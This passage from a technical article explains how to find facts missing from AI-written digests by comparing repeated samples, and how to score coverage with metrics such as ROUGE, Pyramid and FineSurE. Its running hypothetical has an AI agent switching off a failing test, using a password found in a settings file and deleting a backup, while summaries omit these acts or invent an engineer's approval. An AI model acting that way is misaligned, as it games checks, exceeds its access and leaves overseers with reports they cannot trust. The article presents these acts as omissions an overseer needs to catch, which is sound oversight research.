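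Combining the first run with one human reviewer's choices found 97.2% of the eligible papers, but required reading 648 papers instead of 548. This comparison favours the human, whose choices helped determine which papers got a full reading. Still, it suggests that a different reader adds more than a second attempt by the same one.

Pooling helped much more in a test of an automated fact-checker. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) had GPT-5.4 answer 160 questions about European heart-disease guidelines. A smaller model then checked each claim against passages from the guidelines. They ran the process three times with each of four methods of finding the passages, audited every flagged claim, and confirmed 59 distinct fabrications. Depending on the search method, a single run caught an average of 36%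 to 41% of these, and three runs together caught 71% to 80%.

This is almost exactly what the formula predicts for independent runs (73% to 80%), but the result makes the checker look better than it is. GPT-5.4 wrote new answers for each run, so some fabrications didn't appear in every run. The 59 also include only errors that at least one run flagged, so the true detection rates are probably lower.

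False alarms accumulate too. Across all runs, the checker flagged 160 distinct claims, 101 of which weren't confirmed fabrications. A majority vote would remove some of these false alarms but also many real errors, because more than half of the fabrications each search method caught were flagged in only one of the three runs. Three runs cost about five cents per question, so the main drawback of pooling is the time someone spends reviewing the extra flags.

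For open-ended research, even ten runs may be far too few. In *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System* (2026), a system that writes reports with cited web sources answered one query ten times. For most types of item, such as named organisations, the number of distinct items was still rising almost linearly at the tenth run. The median pair of reports shared only about 1% of their cited sources. A digest has a fixed source, so the number of distinct facts should level off sooner. Drawing samples in small groups shows when this happens, though some facts may still be missing from every sample.

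### Ways to vary the samples

An exact repeat costs about as much as the original digest and still misses whatever the model systematically omits. Changing something between samples may reveal more omissions for the same money.

**Temperature** is the easiest thing to change. Nicholson compared it with rewording the prompt on two small models from 2024. When the exact prompt was repeated at temperature zero, the number of distinct answers from GPT-4o mini was 24% of the number of runs. Rewording the prompt raised this to 57%, and a temperature of 0.7 without rewording raised it to 99%. These figures measure only differences in wording, and two answers can differ in every sentence and still contain the same facts.

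There is little evidence about how temperature affects content. In the test with the interview transcript, outputs at temperatures of 0.7 to 1.0 captured more detail than outputs at 0.1 to 0.3, though less consistently. Inconsistency is a drawback in a digest but useful in samples drawn only to suggest missing facts, so it makes sense to write the digest at its usual temperature and draw the extra samples at a higher one. A higher temperature also makes unlikely words more likely, including wrong ones, so the reader may have more false suggestions to check against the source.

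**Rewording the request** is useful mainly because it can change a fact's inclusion probability. Suppose p is 0 with one wording and 0.44 with another. Two samples with the first wording would never reveal the fact, while one sample with each wording has a 44% chance of revealing it. Two samples that both had the average p of 0.22 would have a 39% chance. The drawback is that a new wording can change the task. A request for "all clinical details" will turn up facts that a short handover note doesn't need, and someone then has to sort through them. The samples also can't be used to estimate how often the original request leaves a fact out.

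**Reordering the source** might help. *Behavioral Analysis* cites two earlier studies in which summarisers favoured material near the beginning or end of a document, so moving a middle section to the front should make its facts more likely to appear. None of the studies described above tested how many omissions this would reveal. Reordering is safest with a set of separate documents. In a transcript or log, the order carries information, and a model that reads a corrected dose before the original may report the wrong one.

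**Splitting the source** has better support. When Figalová and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 all 1,131 records at once, it found 66.8% of the eligible papers, compared with 82.6% when it received them in files of about 100. Gemini 3 improved from 66.1% to 77.2%. The comparison wasn't fully controlled, but both gains are larger than the roughly five points gained by repeating the GPT-5.4 run. But papers in a literature search don't depend on one another, while notes in a hospital record can. One note may record that a doctor stopped a drug, and another, a week later, that the patient is taking it again. If the two notes go into separate requests, the model can't report the interruption in either output.

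## Comparing the samples to list what one of them left out

Once several digests of the same source exist, finding what one of them left out is mostly bookkeeping.

### The procedure

1. **Split.** Break every sample, including the digest under test, into fact units.
2. **Merge.** Group the units that state the same fact in different words, so that each fact has one entry.
3. **Tabulate.** Give each fact a row and each sample a column, and mark which samples contain which facts.
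4. **List the candidates.** Take every fact that at least one other sample contains and the digest under test lacks.
5. **Check each candidate.** Look for it in the source and drop it if the source doesn't support it. Then reread the digest, and drop the candidate if it is there in other words.
6. **Rank the rest.** Apply whatever standard decides what the digest had to contain, such as a severity rubric. Drop the facts it didn't need and put the most serious omissions first.

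A model can do the first four steps unattended. Step 5 should produce a line number or a short quotation from the source for each remaining candidate, so that a reader can confirm it in seconds.

### An example with ten facts

Suppose a company has an AI agent fix a bug in its billing program, and a supervisor reads a summary of the agent's log instead of the log. Ten facts belong in the summary. The supervisor receives summary A, then samples four more, B to E.

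| Fact | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 to F5: the task, the cause of the fault, the file changed, the repair and the final test result | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| F6: the agent updated a software library | yes | yes | yes | yes | – |
| F7: its first repair failed | – | yes | yes | – | yes |
| F8: it switched off a test that kept failing | – | yes | – | yes | – |
| F9: it used a password that it found in a settings file | – | – | – | – | yes |
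| F10: it deleted a backup to free disk space | – | – | – | – | – |
| Invented: an engineer approved the change | – | – | yes | – | – |

Digest A contains six of the ten facts. The candidate omissions, found in other digests but not in A, are F7, F8, F9 and the engineer's approval. The supervisor finds F7, F8 and F9 in the log but no approval, and so rejects the approval as invented. That leaves three of A's four omissions. The comparison can't reveal the fourth, F10, because no digest mentions the deleted backup.

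If the supervisor ranks the final list by how many digests mention each fact, the failed first repair comes top and the password comes last. Ranking by severity would probably reverse that order. How often a model mentions a fact reflects the model's habits, which only weakly match experts' priorities.

The same table also shows what the other digests lack. B is the fullest, with eight facts, so a supervisor who wanted a better starting point could switch to it with no extra work. But B lacks the password, and the five digests together contain nine of the ten facts.

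### How finely to split

In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) compared ways of scoring the individual claims in long answers. They split the answers into claims with a language model, which they prompted to write one independent fact per line and to use names instead of pronouns. One example in the prompt splits a sentence about the astronaut Michael Collins into eight claims. Three of these overlap: Collins was the Command Module Pilot, was the Command Module Pilot for the Apollo 11 mission, and was the Command Module Pilot for the Apollo 11 mission in 1969. If a digest left out this role, the candidate list would have three entries for one omission.

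The splitting itself seems accurate. Two members of the team checked 410 units from 15 answers. They found one unit that misstated the answer, 13 that a reader couldn't interpret without the surrounding text, and three facts the model had failed to extract.

Splitting samples into sentences costs less than splitting them into claims, because ordinary software can find where sentences end. Thirukovalluru, Huang and Dhingra (2024) used sentences in *Atomic Self-Consistency for Better Long Form Generations* because having a model split 50 samples for every question would have cost too much. But the sentences in Bouchard and colleagues' answers held about five claims each. If digest A contains four of the five claims in a sentence from digest E, a program that compares whole sentences may well count the sentence as present, so the fifth claim would never become a candidate.

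Very small units cause a different problem, because a fact can depend on its context. Suppose a log records that the agent switched off a test after an engineer told it to. A unit that keeps only "the agent switched off a test" makes this look like misconduct. Jiang, Ruan and colleagues (2024), in *Graph-based Uncertainty Metrics for Long-form Language Model Outputs*, acknowledge that their method assumes claims can stand alone, which isn't always true. A sensible compromise is to give each event its own unit and include in it any numbers, conditions and negations, and who reported the event.

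### How to decide that two units match

Jiang and colleagues merge claims one sample at a time, a method Bouchard and colleagues adopted. A model starts with a list of the claims from one sample, then goes through the claims from the next. It adds a claim only if no claim on the list entails it. One claim entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. For example, "the agent updated a library to version 4" entails "the agent updated a library", but not the other way round.

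This makes the list depend on the order of the samples. The model drops the general claim if the specific claim about version 4 comes first, but keeps both if the general claim comes first.

Matching can go wrong when a model fails to recognise a paraphrase, such as "logged in with a stored credential" for "used a password that it found in a settings file". The model then lists the fact as a possible omission even though the digest includes it. Checking the source won't reveal this mistake, because the source supports the fact, so step 5 includes rereading the digest.

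The opposite mistake, merging two different claims, does more damage. Suppose digest A mentions that the agent updated a library, and another sample adds that the new version has a known security flaw. If the model merges the two, the table shows A as containing the merged claim, so the flaw never reaches the candidate list and no later step can restore it. Bouchard and colleagues' merging prompt makes this more likely because it lets the model drop a claim that the list already "fully entailed or mentioned", and a model could easily count the flaw as mentioned because the list includes the update.

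When in doubt, it is better to keep two units separate, because a wrong merger hides an omission, while an unnecessary candidate takes the reader only a moment to check. A stricter rule is to merge two units only if each entails the other. A digest that includes a specific fact also counts as including the general fact it entails, but not the other way around.

Thirukovalluru and colleagues matched sentences with a faster method that needs no language model. They converted each sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then grouped sentences with similar embeddings and kept the longest sentence to represent each group. Grouping sentences this way is risky for a digest, because sentences that differ only in a number or a "not" can have very similar embeddings. Choosing the longest sentence also favours versions with invented details added.

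The number of comparisons grows quickly with the number of claims and samples. In Bouchard and colleagues' tests, an answer had about 25 claims and came with ten further samples. Comparing every claim with every claim in those samples would have taken about 6,250 comparisons per question, which the team considered too expensive. Comparing each distinct claim with each whole sample took about 750. Finding the omissions from just one digest takes even fewer, because each unit from the other samples can be checked against that digest and only the units it lacks need merging. With four other samples of 25 units each, that is 100 checks. The resulting table is incomplete, so it can't be used to test the other digests.

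### Why a rare claim need not be false

Researchers first compared samples to find fabrications, treating a claim missing from the other samples as a warning sign. In *SelfCheckGPT*, Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) had GPT-3 write 238 encyclopedia-style passages from memory and drew 20 more samples for each. In one version of the method, a model judges whether each sample supports a sentence from the passage. A "no" counts as 1 and a "yes" as 0, and the average is the sentence's suspicion score. A sentence that only one of the 20 samples supports therefore scores 0.95.

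A sample counts as "no" whether it contradicts the sentence or never mentions the subject. Another version uses a model that classifies pairs of texts as entailment, contradiction or neutral, but discards the neutral class and rescales the probabilities of the other two. If a sample doesn't mention the subject, its score then depends on the small probabilities left in those two classes.

GPT-3 wrote these passages from memory, and annotators judged 73% of the 1,908 sentences at least partly inaccurate. It was therefore reasonable to treat a claim that the other samples didn't repeat as probably wrong.

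The same evidence means much less when most claims are true. Suppose a false claim has a 70% chance of appearing in exactly one of five samples, and a true claim has a 10% chance. If 73% of the distinct claims are false, the probability that a claim seen only once is false is

(0.73 × 0.70) / (0.73 × 0.70 + 0.27 × 0.10) ≈ 95%.

A model that is given the source invents far less. The doctors who checked notes for Asgari and colleagues marked only 1.5% of the sentences as fabricated. The share in a pooled list will be higher, since every sample can add its own inventions. If it is 5%, the same formula implies that 27% of the claims seen only once would be false.

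In *Stochastic Incompleteness*, 22% of Llama 4 Scout's heart-attack summaries mentioned the blocked artery. At that rate, there is a 41% chance that exactly one summary in a set of five mentions it. A detector that flags claims appearing in only one summary would flag the mention of the artery, even though it is correct and the other four summaries left it out.

Semantic entropy, which Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, measures disagreement among answers to a question. It targets what the team calls confabulations, meaning wrong answers that are also arbitrary, so that another attempt would probably give a different one. The method groups answers that mean the same thing and computes

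SE = −Σ p(C) ln p(C),

where p(C) is the share of answers in group C. If ten answers all agree, the entropy is 0. If eight agree and the other two each differ, it is 0.64, and if all ten differ it is 2.30. High entropy suggests that the model is guessing.

*SeSE* (Zhao, Peng and colleagues, 2025) tested later versions of these ideas on 7,407 claims that DeepSeek-V3.1 and Gemini 3 Flash had made from memory. AUROC was 0.61 to 0.65 for SelfCheckGPT, 0.78 to 0.85 for semantic entropy computed from counts, and 0.81 to 0.86 for the team's own method, which also gives a claim a worse score if it has few links to the rest of the samples. *SelfCheck-Eval* (2026) includes a simpler check for words that are unusual among the samples. All these methods treat isolation as a sign of error, so their accuracy on questions answered from memory does not indicate how well they would sort the candidates from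 a set of digests.

In the example, the password and the engineer's approval each appear in one of the five digests. A frequency threshold would therefore keep both or discard both, so someone has to look in the log.

The table can still help flag errors if it records contradictions separately from omissions. If the final test is listed as a pass in D and a failure in E, at least one of them is wrong, and the supervisor should check the result even though both digests include one. If E doesn't mention the library update, that isn't evidence of whether the update happened.

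Another way to test a rare claim is to ask the model about it directly, which worked for the blocked artery. For long answers, one form of semantic entropy turns each claim into a question, draws several answers and measures their agreement. Bouchard and colleagues found that scorers of this type did poorly, with AUROCs of 0.56 to 0.65, partly because it was hard to write good questions. To test the claim that Katherine Ryan was an actor, a model might ask what Ryan's profession was and get "comedian" or "writer", which are also correct. These models were answering from memory and might well do better if given the source. But a model can misread a source the same way every time, and if the source is available, it is simpler to find the relevant passage.

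### Claim-response graphs

Jiang and colleagues' graph is the comparison table drawn as a network. Each sample and each distinct claim is a point, and a line joins a claim to every sample that entails it. The number of lines at a claim, called its degree, is the number of samples that entail it.

The graph also shows what kind of company a claim keeps. Two claims can each appear in one sample, but one of those samples may have more in common with the rest. Closeness centrality measures this as the number of other points in the graph divided by the sum of their distances from the claim, where distance is the number of lines on the shortest path. (The formula has an extra factor for graphs that fall into separate pieces.)

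The example has 15 points: five digests, the nine facts that at least one of them contains, and the invented approval. The password (F9) is one step from digest E, two steps from each of the six other facts in E, three from each of the other four digests, and four from each of the remaining three claims. Its distances to the 14 other points add up to 37, so its closeness is 14/37, or 0.38. The approval's distances add up to 35, which gives 0.40. A fact that all five digests contain scores 0.61.

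The invention therefore looks slightly more trustworthy than the password, but only because digest C happens to share one more fact with the other digests than digest E does. A different arrangement of facts could reverse the order, but measuring closeness still wouldn't involve checking the log, and neither does a simple count.

Closeness did help Jiang and colleagues find fabrications in claims about people and other subjects with Wikipedia pages. For biographies written by GPT-3.5, with five samples per graph, closeness had an AUROC of 0.89, compared with 0.84 for counting. False claims tended to be further from the other claims, which fits the idea that fabrications are outside the core of claims a model keeps repeating. But true facts that a model seldom mentions are also outside that core.

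Bouchard and colleagues found little benefit from the graph. They tested five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o, on two sets of questions. A simple scorer that averages the probability that each sample entails the claim had the best AUROC in three of the ten combinations of model and question set, and came within 0.01 of the best in the other seven. It also needs fewer comparisons, and they recommend it as the default.

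That recommendation doesn't apply to finding omissions. The simple scorer splits only the answer under test into claims and looks for each one in the other samples, so it can't find a fact that the answer lacks. A search for omissions has to split the other samples into claims and look for those in the answer. In these tests, the pooled samples contained on average 2.2 to 3.2 times as many distinct claims as the original answer, so there is plenty to find. However, some of the extra claims were false, and digests of a fixed source should vary less.

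The advice on sample size doesn't apply to an omission search either. The simple scorer hardly improved after five samples, because five are enough to score a fixed set of claims. An omission search can keep finding new facts after the fifth sample.

Filtering digests for fabrications can even create omissions. Jiang and colleagues proposed deleting the low-scoring claims and having a model write a new answer from the rest. When Bouchard and colleagues discarded the lower-scoring half of the claims in biographies written by Gemini 2.5 Flash, accuracy rose from 72% to about 90%. Out of every 100 claims, 72 were true, and the filter kept 50, of which about 45 were true, so it removed about 27 true claims along with 23 false ones. Bouchard and colleagues warn that the rewritten answers can seem more certain than they should, because the reader no longer sees the doubtful claims. In the example,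 keeping only what appears in at least three digests would remove the invented approval, but also the switched-off test and the password.

### Merging the samples into a fuller text

A model can combine the samples into a new, fuller digest instead of listing what one of them lacks. Atomic Self-Consistency (Thirukovalluru et al.) does this with 50 answers to a question. It groups similar sentences, keeps the groups that are large enough, and has a model write an answer from one sentence in each remaining group.

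On questions with several valid readings, ChatGPT's single answers contained 37.1% of the expected short answers, while the merged answers contained 44.1%. The merged answers were nearly twice as long, at about 101 words compared with 56. Length alone doesn't explain the gain, since the longest of each set of 50 answers contained only 37.8%.

The method's drawbacks are easiest to see on QAMPARI, a set of questions whose answers are lists. Each listed item is a unit, and no rewriting is needed. Precision is the share of listed items that are correct, and recall is the share of correct items that the list includes.

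| How ChatGPT's list was made | Items | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 5.2 | 21.4% | 13.8% |
| Merged: items that recur often enough | 7.1 | 23.0% | 20.5% |
| Merged: same number of items, picked at random | 7.1 | 11.9% | 10.1% |
| Merged: items that a Wikipedia passage supports | 40.8 | 13.4% | 29.8% |
| Every correct item in the 50 answers | – | – | 40.1% |

Filtering by frequency improved both measures over a single answer, so it is a good choice for someone who wants a better list and has nothing to check it against. But the 50 answers together contained 40.1% of the correct items, and the merged list contained only 20.5%. Filtering lost about half of the correct items in the answers, which is too many for someone looking for omissions.

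The Wikipedia row shows how a careless source check can fail. The check retrieved five passages for each item and accepted the item if a model judged that any one of them supported it. This recovered more correct items than frequency did, but about 35 of the 41 items on the average list were wrong. A digest's source is a better reference than a handful of retrieved passages because it is complete and is what the digest is supposed to reflect. But a check that accepts the first loosely related passage as support would still accept invented items. In a log, it could also accept an action that the agent later reversed.

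In *Multi2*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested merging on summaries. GPT-4o mini summarised sets of news articles under several differently worded prompts, and a model then combined the summaries. They extracted facts from a human-written summary of the same articles and measured what share of those facts each output contained.

A single summary contained 47.1% of these facts. Merging six summaries raised this to 51.7% when the merging model was given only the summaries, and to 54.6% when it also had the articles. Choosing the best of the six by a model's vote gave 48.3%, since a chosen summary still has its own gaps. The gains levelled off at around five samples.

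Merging may explain only part of the best result. When the merging model could see the articles, merging just two summaries already reached 52.4%, achieving about 70% of the total gain. The model could also add facts from the articles that were missing from every summary. Cao and colleagues didn't test how much a model would improve a single summary by rereading the articles, so the effects of merging and rereading are hard to separate.

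Their coverage score also doesn't penalize extra statements, so a merged summary could include one fabrication from each of its six samples without losing points. The team didn't count fabrications separately. Jiang and colleagues did measure accuracy when they drew claims from several samples instead of one. Using several samples gave a better trade-off when they wanted many claims in the answer, but it lowered the highest accuracy they could reach.

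The merging step can add details that aren't in the samples. Thirukovalluru and colleagues' prompt for ambiguous questions ends with the instruction "Also, add any missing details." In one of the prompt's examples, the answer names a character's father as Ralf and places Auschwitz in occupied Poland, although neither detail is in the sentences to be merged. Such additions may be acceptable in a general answer, but a digest should contain only what is in its source.

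For a digest, merging is safer after the source check. The supervisor would keep digest A and add the failed repair, the switched-off test and the password, each with its line number in the log. If a model then rewrites the result to read more smoothly, the supervisor should check that all nine facts are still there, because rewriting can drop them again.

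## Scoring coverage with measures from summarization research

A list of missing facts is enough to repair one digest, but comparing two models or prompts over hundreds of digests requires a score. Researchers were calculating such scores long before language models wrote summaries. Their measures differ mainly in the source of the required content and the test for whether a digest contains it.

### Word overlap

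The cheapest measure is ROUGE, which Chin-Yew Lin introduced in 2004. It counts how much of the wording of a human-written reference summary also appears in the digest. For runs of N consecutive words,

ROUGE-N recall = runs that the digest shares with the reference / all runs in the reference.

ROUGE-1 counts single words and ROUGE-2 counts pairs.

Suppose a 200-word reference includes the sentence "The agent deleted a backup to free disk space". If a digest matches the reference but omits this nine-word sentence, its ROUGE-1 recall is 191/200, or 95.5%. If another digest instead rewords the sentence as "It erased saved copies because storage was running out", its recall is also about 95.5%, because none of the new words match the original sentence. Omitting the fact therefore lowers the score only slightly, and by about as much as rewording it.

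Ordinary differences in wording are far larger than a loss of 4.5 points and would hide it. Teufel and van Halteren (2004), in *Evaluating information content by factoid analysis*, cite an average word overlap of only 47% between two human summaries of the same document.

Zou, Song and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Omission in Dialogue Summarization*, measured how closely ROUGE tracks omissions. They built OLDS, a collection of chats, e-mail threads, meetings and customer-service conversations with summaries by six models that are now very old. A program picked the utterances that best matched the human-written reference summary. It then marked an utterance as omitted if the model's summary lacked some of the words that the utterance shared with the reference. In one chat about a depressed friend, a speaker plans to ask another friend, a psychologist, for advice. The model's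 summary mentioned asking a friend but not the friend's profession, so the program marked that utterance as omitted. Three annotators accepted about 95% of the label sets they checked.

A summary's omission rate in OLDS is

omitted words / all words that the selected utterances share with the reference.

ROUGE-1 correlated with this rate at between −0.41 and −0.57 across the five sources of conversations. The correlation was about as strong for BERTScore, which compares meaning. A correlation of −0.5 accounts for a quarter of the variation, and it probably overstates how well ROUGE tracks omissions, because the omission labels also come from matching words against the reference.

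Zou and colleagues then trained small language models to find the omitted utterances without seeing the reference. The best F1 score, which combines precision and recall, ranged from 41% to 51% depending on the type of conversation. In one set of chats, F1 was 56% on summaries by the weakest summariser and 38% on those by one of the strongest. Some of that drop occurs because better summaries have fewer omissions, so false alarms make up a larger share of the flagged utterances. The share of omitted words that the detector recovered fell only from 67% to 61%.

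### Weighting facts by how many people mention them

In the early 2000s, the main public evaluation of summarisers, the Document Understanding Conference, scored each summary against a single human one. The scores depended heavily on who had written the human summary. Some human summaries scored as low as 0.1 against another person's, while some machine summaries scored 0.5.

In *Evaluating Content Selection in Summarization*, Nenkova and Passonneau (2004) proposed the Pyramid method, which uses several human summaries. Annotators split the summaries into content units no longer than a clause and group those that mean the same thing. A unit's weight is the number of summaries that contain it. For example, four people summarised news stories about the Lockerbie bombing. All four said that two Libyans were accused, so that unit has a weight of 4. Three gave 1991 as the year of the indictment,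 so that unit has a weight of 3.

This method also compares repeated samples, but people write them rather than a model. A unit's weight divided by the number of writers estimates the chance that another writer would include it. *The Pyramid Method*, a later article by Nenkova, Passonneau and McKeown, therefore treats variation between writers as information about importance.

The number of people who include a fact is probably better evidence of its importance than the number of one model's samples that include it. People have different habits and some idea of what a reader needs, while the samples all share one model's habits. But the weight still measures popularity, so a fact that one careful writer noticed and three others overlooked gets a weight of 1, however serious it is.

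The Pyramid score compares a summary's total weight with the best total possible for its size. If the summary has X units,

P = total weight of its units / highest total weight that any X units could have.

A unit that no reference summary contains has a weight of 0.

In the ten-fact example, digests B to E serve as the four writers and digest A is the summary under test. A can't contribute to the weights, because it would add a point to every fact it contains. Facts F1 to F5 have a weight of 4 each, F6 and F7 have 3, F8 has 2 and F9, the password, has 1. The supervisor has already rejected the invented approval, and no digest mentions the deleted backup (F10).

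| Score for digest A | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| True coverage | 6 of the 10 required facts | 60% |
| Share of the pooled facts | 6 of the 9 real facts that any digest mentions | 67% |
| Original Pyramid score | 23 / 23, the best total for six facts | 100% |
| Pyramid score against the best seven facts | 23 / 26 | 88% |
| Share of all observed weight | 23 / 29 | 79% |

Digest A gets a perfect Pyramid score because no other six facts weigh more than the six it has. A digest that stated only the task would also get 100%, with 4 out of 4. Nenkova and Passonneau were comparing summaries of about 100 words each, so it made sense to measure how well each writer used the space. A score meant to find omissions should divide by all the observed weight instead. The fourth row is a reasonable compromise when the digest has a length limit, because seven facts is about the length of the other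 digests.

Even 79% is well above the true coverage. Most of the facts missing from A seldom appear in the other digests, so they get little or no weight. Weighting by frequency makes the score least sensitive to the omissions that are hardest to find by sampling.

### How many reference summaries a stable score needs

Nenkova and Passonneau collected ten human summaries for each of three sets of news stories and tested how the scores changed as they added summaries to the pyramid. With only one summary in the pyramid, a score could vary by as much as 0.5 depending on who had written that summary. They concluded that a pyramid needs at least five summaries for its scores to rank other summaries reliably.

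One of their cases shows how a small pyramid can hide an omission. A summary of stories about Philippine Airlines scored 0.76 against three other summaries and contained three of the four facts that all three writers had mentioned. Against nine other summaries, it scored 0.52 and contained only a third of the facts that at least six writers had mentioned. It left out the airline's rescue talks with Cathay Pacific, the collapse of those talks, the airline's refusal to cut jobs, and the president's deal to end the shutdown. The small pyramid included all four facts, but with lower weights.

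Five summaries are enough for a score, but not for a complete list of facts. Nenkova and Passonneau found 34 to 40 distinct units in four summaries and about 60 in ten. The score depends mostly on heavy units, which appear in many summaries, so a few writers are enough to find them. Each new writer keeps adding light units, which appear in few summaries.

Teufel and van Halteren tested much larger groups of summaries. They collected 50 summaries of a BBC report on the killing of the Dutch politician Pim Fortuyn and 20 of an article on Iraq's invasion of Kuwait. They split the summaries into "factoids", each only as small as needed to capture the differences between summaries. If one summary says that the victim "was killed" and another says he "was shot dead", the annotator records three factoids: there was an attack, the victim died, and the attacker used a gun. The first summary lacks the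 factoid about the gun. To score a summary, they count how many reference summaries contain each of its factoids and add up the counts.

The number of factoids was still growing steadily after all 20 or 50 summaries. About half of the growth came from new information and half from splitting old factoids into smaller ones, so the curve somewhat overstates how much content the earlier summaries missed. The Kuwait article was only 573 words long, but its 20 short summaries produced about 150 factoids.

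Two annotators working separately agreed closely on which factoids from an existing list a summary contained (kappa 0.86 to 0.87), but less closely when each had to draw up the list (0.70). Marking a 100-word summary took about ten minutes. A language model can now do the marking far more cheaply, but drawing up the list is still the harder part.

### Counting required facts

Later measures mostly drop the weights and count facts. Atomic content units, introduced in 2023, are short statements that annotators take from a single reference summary. Other annotators then check each one against the summary under test. FineSurE, from 2024, gives the checking to a language model and calculates

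completeness = key facts that the digest contains / all key facts.

Conciseness, a companion score to completeness, is the share of the digest's sentences that contain at least one key fact. A low conciseness score shows when a digest has reached high completeness by including nearly everything.

If the list contains all ten facts in the example, A's completeness is 60%, which is its true coverage. If the list comes from a reference summary that also omits the deleted backup, A's completeness rises to 67%. Because the formula is so simple, nearly all the possible error comes from the list or the matching.

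Loose matching inflates the score. The summary "the agent ran into trouble with the tests" is about the same subject as the claim "the agent switched off a test that kept failing", but it doesn't reveal what the agent did. *Don't Scroll Back* (2026), a study of summarising conversations as they unfold, has a useful rule for such cases. The judge splits a claim into its specific subject and what happened to it, and gives credit only if a reader could recover both from the summary alone. A summary scores zero if it mentions only the general topic, or if it mentions the right subject but a different event.

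Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) applied matching like FineSurE's on a large scale in *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization*. Their benchmark, OmniCSEval, has 1,800 conversations, from short chats to meetings and film scripts of up to 32,000 tokens. They asked 28 models to summarise each conversation and scored the 50,400 summaries against 27,631 key facts, about 15 per conversation.

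GPT-5 had the highest average completeness, at 82%, and the other 27 models ranged from 42% to 74%. The models differed most on meetings, where GPT-5 included 81% of the key facts and GPT-4o included only 37%. Every model's faithfulness, the share of its statements that the source supports, was between 91% and 96%, so measuring accuracy alone would have missed nearly all of the differences between the models. The scores are out of date, since all of these models date from 2025 or earlier.

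Models that reason before answering tended to leave out less. DeepSeek-R1 included 72% of the key facts, compared with 60% for the similar DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't reason first. The models were asked only to summarise the conversation, with no length limit, so differences in summary length may explain some of the difference between models.

The matching in OmniCSEval looks dependable. Against 1,871 decisions by human annotators, the judge model, DeepSeek-V3.2, had an F1 score of 0.96. Across three runs of the whole scoring process, agreement on the completeness of individual summaries was 0.98, where 1 is perfect, compared with about 0.85 for the original FineSurE procedure.

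The list of key facts is easier to question. Gemini 3 Pro proposed the facts and then reviewed them. It rejected 4,759, and human reviewers restored 1,659 of those. But the reviewers saw only the rejected facts, so they couldn't remove an unimportant fact that the model had kept or add an important one that it had never proposed. If Gemini missed an important fact from a meeting, a summary that also left it out lost no points.

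### Grouping facts by their role or importance

A single percentage doesn't show whether a digest lost a few details throughout or the whole explanation for a decision. *ARC* (Elaraby and Litman, 2026) scores summaries of court cases by the parts of the legal argument: the issue before the court, the reasons and the conclusion. A model splits each required argument into facts, and a judge model marks each fact as covered, missing or misstated. An argument's score is the share of its facts that the summary covers, and the summary's score is the average over the required arguments.

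One case was about a warrant to search a house for weapons from an attempted robbery. The summary included one of the three facts in the issue (the warrant, but not the weapons or the robbery), one of the three in the reason, and both in the conclusion. Its ARC score is (1/3 + 1/3 + 1)/3, or 56%, although it contained only four of the eight facts. Averaging by argument gives each fact in a short argument more influence, regardless of how much the fact matters. Losing a fact from the conclusion would lower the score by 17 points, compared with 11 for a fact from the issue.

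Elaraby and Litman tested eight small open-weight models on 1,049 Canadian cases. The summaries lacked between 28% and 47% of the required facts and misstated 3% to 6%. The models usually covered conclusions best. This is dangerous in a digest, because a reader who gets a clear conclusion has little reason to suspect that the reasons are incomplete.

As an overall score, ARC has at most a small advantage over word overlap. On 87 summaries that two legal experts had rated for coverage, its correlation with their ratings was 0.59, compared with 0.54 for ROUGE-1 and 0.52 for BERTScore. With so few summaries, a gap of 0.05 could easily be due to chance. ARC is more useful in practice because it also lists the missing facts and the part of the argument each belongs to.

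*Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different weakness of flat lists, which handle poorly the cases where an answer needs enough examples of something but no particular one, or needs steps in the right order. Its benchmark, GAMUT, has 1,813 questions about photographs, mostly from smart glasses, such as what a dish is and how to prepare it. The answers draw on general knowledge or research rather than summarize a fixed source, but the scoring method would work for either.

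The rubric for each question can include five kinds of item: single facts, lists where every entry is required, lists where a few entries are enough, ordered processes, and relationships. Fixed rules turn these into about 15 checks. For a list of seven acceptable dishes, an answer passes one check by naming at least two, and seven less important checks each give credit for one dish. This approach also suits a log where an agent ran thirty similar searches. A digest should probably mention the searches and give an example or two, but scoring it against a flat list would count most of the thirty as omissions.

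Each check belongs to one of three tiers: critical, valuable or context. The judge decides whether the answer meets it, partly meets it, misses it or contradicts it. If M, P, S and C are the numbers of each verdict, the score for a tier is

s = (M + 0.5P − 2C) / (M + P + S + 2C).

The final score is 0.6 times the critical tier's score, plus 0.3 times the valuable tier's and 0.1 times the context tier's.

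A contradiction lowers the score much more than an omission. If all ten facts in the example are in one tier, digest A meets six checks and misses four, so it scores 60%. If A had stated that every test stayed switched on, instead of omitting the switched-off test, that check would count as a contradiction and the score would fall to (6 − 2)/(6 + 3 + 2), or 36%. This seems right for a digest, since a reader who finds nothing about the tests may still go and look.

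When a tier is nearly empty, a single fact in it can have too much effect on the score. Suppose the library update is context, the failed first repair is valuable and the other eight facts are critical. A then scores 0.6 × 5/8 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.1 × 1, or 47.5%. Adding the failed repair would raise the score by 30 points, while adding the deleted backup would raise it by only 7.5. In GAMUT, the critical and valuable tiers have about six checks each on average, so the problem should be less common there. Counting the facts in each tier before using the formula on short digests would help identify the problem.

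Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest of the 14 models that Chen and colleagues tested, at 58.7%. It missed 29% of the checks and contradicted 4%. Its score rose to 73.7% when the questions named the object in the photograph, so some of the apparent omissions came from failing to recognise the object. Two judge models from different developers ranked all 14 models in the same order.

### Asking questions that the digest should answer

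Another way to score coverage is to write questions about the source and try to answer them using only the digest. The score is the share of questions for which the digest gives the same answer as the source. In the example, "Which credentials did the agent use?" has an answer in the log but not in digest A.

Only questions written from the source and answered from the digest can reveal an omission. Many of the earlier question-answering measures concentrated on fabrications, which a test finds by taking questions from the digest and answers from the source. Questions from the source don't depend on other digests, so they can reveal that the deleted backup was left out, which comparing the five samples could not.

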